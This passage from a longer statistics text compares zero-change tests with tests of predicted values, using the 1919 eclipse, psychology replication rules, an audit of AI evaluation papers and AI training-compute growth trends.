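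The statistical defence is less straightforward. Earman and Glymour gave the astrograph a standard error of 0.48, similar to Principe's. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody point out that this number is the scatter of the individual results, not the error of their mean. When they use it anyway, the weighted average of all three telescopes is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.16. That is close to Einstein's value and almost six standard errors from Newton's.

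But this calculation favors Einstein more than it appears to. If the 16 plates had only independent random errors, the standard error of their mean would be a quarter of 0.48, or 0.12, and the astrograph would get more weight than the other two telescopes combined. The average would then be about 1.3, more than four standard errors from both theories' predictions. The case for leaving the plates out therefore depends on a *systematic error*, which shifts many plates in the same direction and does not shrink with averaging.

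There was good evidence of such an error. The Sun's heat had apparently distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope, and the focus had recovered by the evening. The last four plates gave very different deflections from the first twelve. The report printed two figures for the deflection, 0.93 if the heat had changed the magnification and 1.52 if it had only blurred the images.

In 1978 staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral plates with a modern machine. They measured the astrograph's plates in two directions, where the original team had used only one, and so could determine the scale much more accurately. Kennefick reports new deflections of 1.90 with a standard error of 0.11 for the 4-inch telescope and 1.55 with a standard error of 0.34 for the astrograph. The astrograph's new value is 0.6 standard errors below Einstein's prediction and 2.0 above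 Newton's, so it now weakly supports Einstein's prediction instead of contradicting it. The Principe plates are lost, so nobody could remeasure them. By 1978 everyone also knew which answer was right, and the physicist Dennis Sciama had suspected in 1969 that eclipse results would have varied more if the observers had not known what to expect.

The astronomers had fixed their predictions in advance, but not their rule for rejecting data. They did have reasons for rejecting the astrograph's data that were independent of the result. According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Davidson, who had operated the astrograph, judged it untrustworthy before the analysis began. But Dyson apparently made the formal decision after seeing the low value, which left room for the accusation sixty years later.

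The complaint about the three options is weaker, because no other theory of the time made a well-founded prediction and the 1920 report allowed for "possible surprises". A deflection of 1.3 with a small error would have refuted all three predictions.

### Meehl's paradox

Newton's law and Einstein's theory both predict that the stars will shift outwards, so rejecting zero supports them equally. Only a test of the predicted numbers can separate them. Applied to the eclipse, the contrast that Paul Meehl drew in 1967 between physics and psychology looks like this:

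| Standard error | Estimates that pass a test of 1.75 | Estimates that show some outward shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.445 (Principe) | 0.88 to 2.62 | above 0.87 |
| 0.178 (Sobral 4-inch) | 1.40 to 2.10 | above 0.35 |
| 0.01 (a much better instrument) | 1.73 to 1.77 | above 0.02 |

Meehl called it a paradox that better methods make tests harder for theories to pass in physics, as in the middle column, and easier to pass in psychology, as in the last column.

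Meehl thought that almost no effects in psychology were exactly zero. If most were, the paradox would matter less, because better measurement would expose the false theories. But ability, personality, schooling, income and family background influence one another and share causes, so nearly everything correlates at least slightly with everything else. He later called these small correlations the "crud factor". A correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant in a sample of 100 people, but only 0.01 in a sample of 55,000, the size of the Minnesota survey he cited. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation. Because 91% of the pairs of variables in that survey were significantly correlated, a researcher who picked a pair at random and guessed the direction of the link would have found "support" about 45% of the time.

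Jacob Cohen objected to the "nil hypothesis" on the same grounds and wanted researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. They seldom did, and he suspected this was because the intervals were embarrassingly wide.

In 1919, however, the nil hypothesis was a serious possibility because nobody had yet shown that gravity acts on light. Eddington wrote before the eclipse that finding no deflection might have the most far-reaching consequences of any result. When a theory predicts exactly zero, testing against zero change tests a point prediction.

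### Replies to Meehl

Many theories are not developed enough to predict more than a direction, and a numerical prediction from them would only give false precision. Finding the direction of an effect can also be informative. Measurements from the two Principe plates could not distinguish Newton's prediction from Einstein's, but they showed that gravity bends light. Meehl himself saw nothing wrong with the significance tests he had used in his early experiments on learning in rats. The directional test loses its value when nearly everyone already expects the direction, or when the crud factor would produce it anyway.

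A theory can also predict a range. A psychologist who cannot justify predicting a correlation of exactly 0.4 may be able to justify predicting one between 0.3 and 0.5, and Meehl favoured tests of this kind. As with a point prediction, better measurement makes the test harder for a false theory to pass. "Greater than zero" is also a range, but so wide that it excludes only half of the possibilities. Physics and psychology therefore differ partly in how narrow their predictions are. Predicting a range also avoids Andrew Gelman's objection that no model of human behaviour is exactly true.

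The third reply is more troublesome because it applies to physics too. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that the telescope's magnification did not change. When a prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be wrong instead of the theory. The Sobral astrograph's measurements, taken at face value, contradicted Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers blamed the mirror. They were probably right, but researchers who can always blame the equipment never have to give up a theory.

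Einstein's theory also predicted a slight reddening of sunlight, which the solar physicist Charles St. John had failed to find when the eclipse report was written. Dyson and colleagues acknowledged the conflict in the report and left it open. Kennefick reports Earman and Glymour's finding that the success of the eclipse result led sceptics such as St. John to reverse their verdict. Astronomers did not measure the reddening unambiguously until the 1960s, so one successful point prediction helped to protect the theory for decades from the apparent failure of another prediction.

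Meehl's answer was that a theory deserves this protection only if it has made risky predictions that came true. Einstein's theory already had. For the extra drift of Mercury's orbit, it gave 43 arcseconds per century, against an observed value of 45 ± 5. A theory that has only predicted directions deserves much less protection, so there is less reason to blame the equipment when its predictions fail.

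### A gap that could hardly be zero

A recent audit of AI research shows how little a researcher can learn from a zero-change test on a very large sample. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined whether academic papers that evaluate language models test the best ones available. They ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the evaluation.

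Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the test of a zero gap gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, about as improbable as a thousand heads in a row. But researchers can rarely test a model better than the best one available, so the gap is almost never negative. It was positive in 10,341 papers, zero in 2,174 and negative in only 153. The test was a *signed-rank test*, which normally sets zero gaps aside and compares the positive gaps with the negative ones. If only ten papers had tested an inferior model and none a better one, it would still have given p = 0.001. The decision rule also required a median above zero, but that only means more than half of the papers tested a model worse than the best available.

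The size of the gap is more informative. In the audit, the typical paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point gap between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends heavily on when each evaluation took place, and fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the tested model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay between evaluation and publication raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical papers gave dates far more often than coding papers. The data reject a gap of zero under every one of these assumptions, but the estimated size varies about fourfold.

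Another of the audit's tests was bound to reject zero. It took papers whose tested model had a better-scoring sibling, meaning a model from the same family released within 90 days of it, and tested whether the gap between the two scores was zero. The audit acknowledges that every such gap is positive by definition, so here too only the size matters. The median gap was 12.63 points, but well over half of the 4,014 papers involved the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes it 91 days, which excludes the pair. Correcting that date lowers the median to 8.54 points, and the test still rejects zero.

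The gap measures how far the tested models were behind the best ones. None of these figures shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong, and only repeating the evaluations with newer models could show whether the results would change.

Some models can work through a problem step by step before answering, and users can often switch this "reasoning mode" on or off. In the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor also decided in advance that their claim of poor reporting would fail if at least 50% of abstracts on such models stated the setting. Only 2.2% did (interval 1.3% to 3.6%), and even in the full texts the share was 21.2% (interval 17.9% to 24.9%). These results support the claim because both intervals lie far below 50%, not because they exclude zero.

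## Psychology's replications of 2015, judged by three rules

A researcher who repeats a published experiment already has a predicted value, because the original study estimated the effect. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported replications of 100 published psychology studies. The share that succeeded depends on the rule for judging success. About 36% of the replications found an effect significantly different from zero. About 47% had a 95% confidence interval that contained the original estimate. 77% fell inside or above a prediction interval that allows for sampling error in both studies.

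### How the project chose and repeated the studies

The studies came from the 488 articles in the 2008 issues of three leading journals, one each for general, social and cognitive psychology. Coordinators offered 158 of these articles to volunteer teams in batches, starting from the first issue of the year. Teams took on 111 articles and finished 100 replications by the deadline. The sample was not random, since few teams could take on a study that needed macaques or a brain scanner.

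By default, each team repeated the last experiment in the article. Before collecting data, the team picked one key result, showed its plan to the original authors and registered the plan publicly. The teams reported every result, whatever the outcome.

To compare results across designs, the collaboration converted them to correlation coefficients where it could. The original correlations averaged 0.403 and the replications 0.197, and the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs. The replications had only slightly larger samples. The median was 54 in the originals and 68 in the replications, on the collaboration's measure of sample size, which for a correlation is the number of participants minus three. If the original estimates were right, these samples still gave the replications an average power of 92%.

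### Three shares and three benchmarks

The significance rule tests each replication against zero change. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported an effect, and 35 of their replications found a significant effect in the same direction.

Checking whether the replication's confidence interval contains the original estimate is a consistency test that treats the predicted value as exact. The collaboration could calculate the standard error of the correlation for 73 studies, and 30 of them passed. Of another 22 studies, which used more complicated tests, 15 passed, for a total of 45 of 95.

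Prasad Patil, Roger Peng and Jeffrey Leek added the prediction interval. Their published paper, *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), gives the figure of 77%. The preprint, by Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, shows how they reached it. About 75% of 92 replications fell inside the interval. Two more came out above it, and the preprint counts those as successes because the effect was even larger than predicted. (Its counts, 70 and 72 out of 92, work out at 76% and 78%, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

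None of these shares should be compared with 100%, because sampling error alone makes some replications fail.

| Rule | Observed share | Share expected from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significantly different from zero, in the same direction | 36% | 92%, if the original estimates were accurate |
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 78.5% |
| Replication inside or above the 95% prediction interval | 77% | 97.5% |

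The observed share falls well short under every rule. Even the seemingly reassuring figure means that about 23% of replications fell below the prediction interval, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Leek and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that some effects did not replicate or that the studies differed in ways the interval doesn't account for. They also simulated 100 perfect versions of the project, using the original correlations as the true ones. Across these versions, between 66% and 89% of replications were significant, so chance can't explain the observed rate of 36%.

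### One pair of correlations under all three rules

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so its sampling error is lopsided when the true value is high. *Fisher's transformation* largely removes the problem:

f = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The error in f roughly follows a bell curve, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of participants. The calculations below use f and convert the results back to r.

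In an invented pair of studies with the project's average correlations and median sample sizes, the original found r = 0.403 with 57 people and the replication found r = 0.197 with 71. On Fisher's scale, the correlations become 0.427 (standard error 0.136) and 0.200 (standard error 0.121).

1. **Against zero.** 0.200 / 0.121 gives z = 1.65 and p = 0.10. The replication fails.
2. **Original inside the replication's interval.** 0.200 ± 1.96 × 0.121 runs from −0.038 to 0.437, or correlations of −0.04 to 0.41. The original estimate is just inside, so the replication passes.
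3. **Replication inside the prediction interval.** The combined standard error is √(0.136² + 0.121²) = 0.182. The interval 0.427 ± 1.96 × 0.182 runs from 0.070 to 0.784, or correlations of 0.07 to 0.66. The replication passes easily.

Different shares of the replications pass the three rules because each rule accepts a different range of results. The table's last column recalculates these ranges for a much larger replication.

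| Rule | Passes with 71 people | Passes with 603 people |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly above zero | above 0.23 | above 0.08 |
| Original inside replication's interval | 0.19 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Replication inside prediction interval | 0.07 to 0.66 | 0.15 to 0.61 |

A replication with 71 people needs a correlation of at least 0.23 to pass the significance rule, 0.19 to pass the confidence interval rule and 0.07 to pass the prediction interval rule, which is why the success rate rises from one rule to the next. The significance rule compares the new result with zero, while the other two compare it with the original estimate. The prediction interval rule also uses a standard error one and a half times as large as the confidence interval rule does.

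A replication can also pass the significance rule and fail the confidence-interval rule. With 603 people, for example, a correlation of 0.197 is clearly above zero and clearly below the original estimate. The real project contained some pairs like this and many imprecise ones, and the rules classified them differently.

The three shares also come from slightly different sets of studies, but this explains little of the gap. Both analyses report results for 73 studies with the simplest test statistics. Of these, 41% passed the confidence-interval rule and 70% fell inside the prediction interval.

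### When a prediction interval includes zero

A prediction interval from a weak original study can be so wide that hardly any replication could fall outside it. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, which reports a similar project on cancer experiments, points out that replications have more difficulty disconfirming an original finding when that finding is more uncertain.

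In an original study of 57 people, a correlation of 0.26 is barely significant. For a replication with 71 people, the prediction interval runs from −0.09 to 0.55, so a correlation of zero would count as consistent with the original. Even with an unlimited number of participants in the replication, the lower limit would rise only to zero. Some of the psychology effects that Leek and colleagues counted as consistent had the opposite sign in the replication.

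A small replication also passes the confidence-interval rule too easily. Its team can fix that by recruiting more people, but they can't reduce the noise in the original study.

The prediction interval is more useful before the replication starts. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, provide software that calculates it from the original effect and the two sample sizes. A team repeating a weak study would see that the interval included zero, so a pass would mean very little.

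### The dispute over the benchmark

The best-known criticism of the project concerned how many replications would be expected to fail by chance. In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

Gilbert and colleagues began with differences between the original studies and the replications. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. To estimate how many failures such differences cause, Gilbert and colleagues used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as an "original" and counted how many of the other laboratories' results fell inside its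 confidence interval. Since 65.5% did, they concluded that more than 34 of the 100 replications would be expected to fail even if every original effect was real.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, first corrected a statistical error. Gilbert and colleagues had written that sampling error alone would put 5% of replications outside the original study's 95% interval. That is true only if the replication is infinitely large. For two equally precise studies, the figure is 16.6%, as derived earlier. Gilbert and colleagues had also reversed the project's rule. They checked whether the replication's estimate fell inside the original study's interval, whereas the project's 47% counts original estimates inside the replications' intervals. For the worked pair, sampling error alone would give a pass rate of 81%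 under the project's rule and 86% under the reversed one.

The reply's strongest point is that nearly all the misses in the 2015 project were on the low side. Only 5% of replications had an interval entirely above the original estimate. When one Many Labs result missed another's interval, it was too high about as often as too low, as one would expect from random differences between laboratories. Random differences in procedure might therefore explain why many of the 2015 replications missed, but not why they nearly all missed in the same direction.

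Gilbert and colleagues' explanation for a one-sided pattern was that changes in procedure had damaged the replications. Before each replication, the teams had asked the original authors to endorse the plan, and 69% did. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time and the others 15.4%. But authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a test of it, and the unendorsed group also included 18 cases in which the authors hadn't replied. Anderson and colleagues add that ratings of how closely a replication matched its original were almost uncorrelated with whether it reached significance (r = 0.015). They suggest revising the unendorsed plans until the original authors accept them and then rerunning the studies, which would separate the two explanations.

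The critics' remaining argument was that the replications had too little power. Only 34% of single-laboratory results in Many Labs fell inside the original study's interval, but the pooled data from all the laboratories replicated 85% of the studies. The reply notes that Many Labs had used a hand-picked mixture of classic and recent findings. Many Labs 3, a later project of the same design, also had very high power but replicated only 30%.

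Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the agreement that pessimism was unjustified, although Anderson and colleagues had rejected their optimism too. Lakens (2016) thought that using the confidence-interval rule had probably been a mistake, because it has no reliable benchmark and is easy to misread.

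### Why original estimates tend to be too high

Nearly all the original studies had reported significant results, and selecting results for significance makes effects look larger on average than they are. Suppose the true correlation is 0.197 and many teams study it with 57 people each. An estimate has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so only about 31% of the teams get a significant positive result. If journals publish only those results, the published correlations will average about 0.34, which is over 70% too high, even if every team did its work honestly.

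This makes the original estimate a biased predicted value. A prediction interval allows for random error around the estimate, but its centre is still too high. A more precise replication is then more likely to contradict the prediction, even though the effect is real.

The bias also leads teams to recruit too few people for replications. A team that believed the original correlation of 0.403 and recruited 71 people would expect a 94% chance of a significant result, but the chance would be 38% if the true correlation were 0.197. According to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), replications sized to detect the original estimate have less power on average than planned.

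In this invented literature, every effect is real and every original estimate is significant. Yet replications with 71 people would pass the significance rule only about 38% of the time and the confidence-interval rule about 73% of the time, and about 92% would fall inside or above the prediction interval. A significance rate of 36% therefore does not mean that most of the original effects were zero. The project's rates under the other two rules, 47% and 77%, are lower than in this example, which suggests that some true effects were smaller still or that the studies differed in other ways.

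The project's results fit this account. Among original studies with p below 0.001, which needed little luck to reach significance, 63% of replications were significant. Among those with p above 0.04, only 2 of 11 were.

Even if journals published every result, findings chosen for replication would be inflated in the same way if replication teams picked only significant ones. Vu argues in a discussion paper that selective publication is unlikely to explain low replication rates by itself. Vu lists other explanations, including researchers trying several analyses until one is significant, real differences between studies, and measurement error in small samples.

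### Simonsohn's small telescopes

Uri Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) offers a test whose target does not depend on the original estimate. The title compares a small study with a telescope too weak to have shown what its owner claims to have seen. The test has two steps:

1. Use the original sample size to find the effect that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting.
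2. Test whether the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than that effect, with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

If it is, any true effect is probably too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. The original result is then weak evidence for the effect, whatever its p-value.

An original study with 57 people has 33% power to detect a correlation of about 0.20. The replication's correlation of 0.197 is neither significantly below that nor significantly above zero, so the result is inconclusive. That seems a fairer description than the "failure" of the significance rule or the "success" of the other two.

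A replication with 71 people was too small to settle the matter reliably. To rule out 0.20, it would need a correlation of about 0.01 or less, which would happen only about half the time if the true correlation were zero. As a rule of thumb, *Small Telescopes* recommends recruiting 2.5 times as many people as the original study. Here that means about 142 people, which raises the chance to nearly 80%.

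The target depends only on the original sample size, so selective publication cannot inflate it. A small original study also gets a high target, which a replication can rule out more easily. Under the prediction interval rule, the same study would have a wide interval, which makes it harder for a replication to contradict. However, a replication that rules out a correlation of 0.20 may still be consistent with a real correlation of 0.05, so the test can discredit the original evidence without showing that there is no effect. The 33% is also a convention, and a different percentage would change some verdicts.

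### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have more rules to choose from. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025), Heyard and colleagues catalogued 50 ways of measuring whether a result replicates, each suited to a somewhat different question. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) describes how the success rate varied with the measure in SCORE, a project that retested 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Its researchers found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, but success rates across their thirteen measures ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

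*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested those thirteen measures on simulated studies resembling SCORE's. At typical sample sizes, none could reliably distinguish successful replications from failed ones, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. The paper recommends checking how a rule performs at the planned sample sizes before using it. It also combines the two studies to estimate the effect, correcting for bias in the original. In the SCORE data, these estimates were much closer to the replications' results than to the originals'.

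*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* favours calculating in advance each replication's probability of reaching significance. Its probabilities predicted the actual outcomes with a smaller average squared error than prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the results. This approach gives each study its own chance of replicating instead of assuming that every true effect should replicate, but the outcome it forecasts is still a significant difference from zero.

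Alongi and colleagues recommend replacing the verdict of success or failure with the probability that the true effect exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold marks an effect large enough to matter, much like an equivalence margin. In one of their examples, two studies of one topic gave estimates of 1.0 and −0.11, and two studies of another gave 0.79 and 0.39. The probability that the average effect exceeds a threshold of 0.1 is almost the same for both topics, 0.81 and 0.80, even though the first pair looks like a failed replication and the second like a success.

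These probabilities depend partly on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much effects vary between studies, since two studies provide little information about that. The example still shows why a mismatch needs an explanation before it counts as a failure. The estimate of −0.11 came from a very noisy study, so Alongi and colleagues would run another study on that topic before deciding whether the effect replicates.

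## Training compute and the 3.4-month doubling time

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 3.53 doublings, or about 11.5-fold growth, a year. Later researchers counted more models over longer periods, and most of their estimates are between 4-fold and 5-fold growth a year.

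OpenAI's trend line covered 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The analysts chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. They aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, and gave no uncertainty interval for the doubling time.

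OpenAI thought the trend might well continue in the short term but made no firm forecast, saying that past trends could not show how long it would last. Cost clearly limited how long the pace could continue. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs at a few million dollars and the world's yearly hardware spending at $1 trillion. If chips had not become cheaper, a hardware budget that started at $5 million and doubled every 3.4 months would have reached that total in about five years.

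### Later counts and their selection rules

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952. A system qualified if it advanced the state of the art and was notable, for example because it had over 1,000 citations. Models from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those. They separated out a "large-scale" group of models that used far more compute than others of their time.

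Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used 333 estimates for models released since 2010. It defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, is 5-fold growth a year since 2020 for language models that were among the five largest. Epoch AI elsewhere gives an interval of 4 to 6.

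The table converts Sevilla and colleagues' estimates from doubling times in months to yearly growth. Their intervals are 95% and Epoch's are 90%, but widening Epoch's to 95% would not change any entry in the last column.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time | Is 11.5 inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla: all milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4 (3.8 to 5.3) | 5.6 months | No |
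| Sevilla: large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 9.9 months | No |
| Sevilla: all models in OpenAI's period | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 9.5 (3.8 to 19.5) | 3.7 months | Yes |
| Sevilla: all models after that | Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 6.3 (3.2 to 12.4) | 4.5 months | Yes |
| Epoch: notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months | No |
| Epoch: notable models, recent | Feb 2022–May 2024 | 4.4 (1.5 to 11.8) | 5.6 months | Yes |
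| Epoch: ten largest at release | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months | No |
| Epoch: notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months | Yes |
| Epoch: five largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5 (4 to 6) | 5.2 months | No |

### Growth continued, but more slowly than 11.5-fold

Zero growth means multiplying by 1 each year, and every interval in the table lies above 1. The zero-change test therefore rejects zero growth for both 2.3-fold and 9.5-fold annual growth, and would have done so whether or not OpenAI's trend had held. The only exception in these sources is a subgroup of 13 game-playing systems, for which Sevilla and colleagues give a doubling-time interval of −4.1 to 35.5 months. The negative limit means that compute shrank in some of their refits, so zero growth can't be ruled out for this subgroup.

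Testing Epoch's newest figure against OpenAI's rate is more informative than testing it against zero growth. On a logarithmic scale, Epoch's 5-fold a year is about 13 standard errors above zero growth and about 7 below OpenAI's 11.5-fold. Epoch says the compute trend for the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5-fold a year. At OpenAI's rate, it would have risen more than a million-fold in that time.

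Four of the nine intervals contain 11.5. One covers the same years as OpenAI's analysis, so it tests the original estimate rather than whether the trend continued. Two others cover short periods and have lower bounds of 3.2 and 1.5, so they would also fit much slower growth. The fourth, for notable language models, is the most favourable to OpenAI's figure, but Epoch attributes that growth to language models starting small and catching up with the largest AI systems around 2020. Since then, growth among the largest language models has been about 5-fold.

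All these tests treat 3.4 months as exact. Testing whether growth has changed also requires a standard error for OpenAI's rate, which OpenAI didn't report. We can substitute the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues for the same period, which is 3.24 doublings a year with a standard error of about 0.60. Epoch's newest figure is 2.32 doublings a year with a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between the two rates has a z of −1.5 and a p of 0.14. A constant growth rate of 11.5-fold a year is clearly wrong for the later years, but this comparison alone does not establish a slowdown, because the early rate is so uncertain.

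Compute for individual models also grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend predicted. Alex Lyzhov's post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimated that compute for the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings at OpenAI's rate. Epoch estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ operations. At OpenAI's rate, 11.5-fold a year, training compute would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, about fourteen times less.

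Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year would have predicted GPT-4's training compute fairly closely, at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵. But Epoch had estimated those rates from data that included GPT-4, so the match doesn't test them independently. Epoch also repeated the exercise with data up to June 2020. Training compute had then been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, which would put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵. The true figure is within that range, but the forecast varied almost ninefold depending on which models the analyst counted.

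### A real slowdown or a different list of models?

Sevilla and colleagues nearly reproduced OpenAI's result with a list of 31 models from the same years. They found a doubling time of 4.5 months for the years after 2017 but 5.7 months for the whole period from 2012 to 2022, which means slower growth than in either part. This is possible because the line fitted to the early years ends at about 10²¹ operations in December 2017, while the line fitted to the later years starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. The drop reflects a change in the mix of models on the list rather than a cut in the compute developers used.

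Sevilla and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies began a separate series of very expensive projects in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, which used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models. A line fitted to data that starts with ordinary models and ends with expensive ones is steeper than the trend in either group. A hundredfold step spread over the five and a quarter years from AlexNet to the end of 2017 is a factor of about 2.4 a year. Multiplying this by the ordinary growth of 4.4-fold a year gives 10.6-fold a year, close to OpenAI's figure.

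The arithmetic is rough, and the researchers are not confident that the two groups are distinct. They picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced their choice. Moving the threshold changes this group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Changing the type of rule has a larger effect. Epoch AI applied both its new definition and the older large-scale one to the same database for 2010 to 2024. Compute grew 5.3-fold a year (interval 4.9 to 5.7) under the new definition, which covers the ten largest models at any time, and 3.7-fold a year (3.4 to 4.0) under the old one. The intervals do not overlap because each allows for chance variation among the models its rule selects, but not for the choice of rule.

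A slowdown also appears when the rule stays fixed. For the ten largest models, a trend that changes pace around 2018 fitted better than a constant one in all of Epoch's *bootstrap* samples (sets of models redrawn at random from the original list). Counting the five largest or the twenty largest instead makes little difference to the overall growth rate. Including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master matters more. It lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because these two exceptionally large systems came just before the break and make later growth look slower.

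OpenAI's rate was 3.53 doublings a year. Epoch's rate for frontier models was 2.79 up to June 2020 and is 2.07 since 2018. Measured in doublings, roughly half of the drop from 3.53 to 2.07 therefore comes from counting different models over somewhat different years, and about half from slower growth. The share from slower growth is probably larger, since Epoch's earlier period already includes more than two of the slower years.

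Epoch's tentative explanation is that early experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and limited budgets. They also suggest that companies may have trained large models without disclosing them, in which case missing data explains part of the apparent slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how AI companies now put a lot of compute into experiments to find good training methods before committing to a large run. Their total compute use can therefore grow faster than the compute used in their largest run.

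### How wide the band around a trend should be

A forecast of next year's largest model needs a prediction interval, not just an interval for the growth rate. The regression prediction interval used earlier for the baseball umpires assumes that an unusually high year has no effect on the next. This is often unrealistic for technology, because once a company has built a larger cluster, its next project starts with that capacity.

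Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore model progress as a *random walk with drift*. They work with the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, which changes each year by

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock shifts every later value too, because the next year's change starts from the new level.

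To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes and extend it from the latest value. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

- The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. An error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ over the forecast, which contributes K²τ²/m.
- Each of the τ future years brings its own shock, and their variances add up to K²τ.

The total variance of the forecast error is

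K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes and a forecast three years ahead, the forecast variance is K²(3 + 9/5), so the standard error is 2.2K. Counting only the uncertainty in the slope would give 1.3K. With 16 past changes the standard error is still 1.9K, and even with unlimited data it could not fall below 1.7K, because more history doesn't reduce the uncertainty from future shocks.

With five past changes, the small-sample multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval extends about 6.1K on either side of the forecast. The shortcut of using 1.96 and only the error in the slope gives 2.6K on either side, less than half the width.

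### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on technologies from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk. They chose a past year, estimated the drift and K from the five yearly changes up to that year, and forecast the years that followed. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up that uses the same procedure, notes that these tests are not independent because many overlap. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by making the same forecasts on simulated histories.

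The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple model assumes that shocks in different years are unrelated, but a year of fast progress tended to follow another, so the shocks accumulated instead of cancelling out. This pattern may arise because the data are yearly averages, which spread a sudden change over two years.

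To correct for this, Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the following year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The variance of the forecast error then becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

where K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Setting θ to zero recovers the simple formula. A single series is too short to estimate θ well, so they used one value for all the technologies. The value that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63, which raises the standard error in the three-year example from 2.2K to about 2.7K. Averaging the estimates from individual series gave only 0.25, but the observed errors were too large for that value. The formula is approximate when m is small, so the tests relied on simulations.

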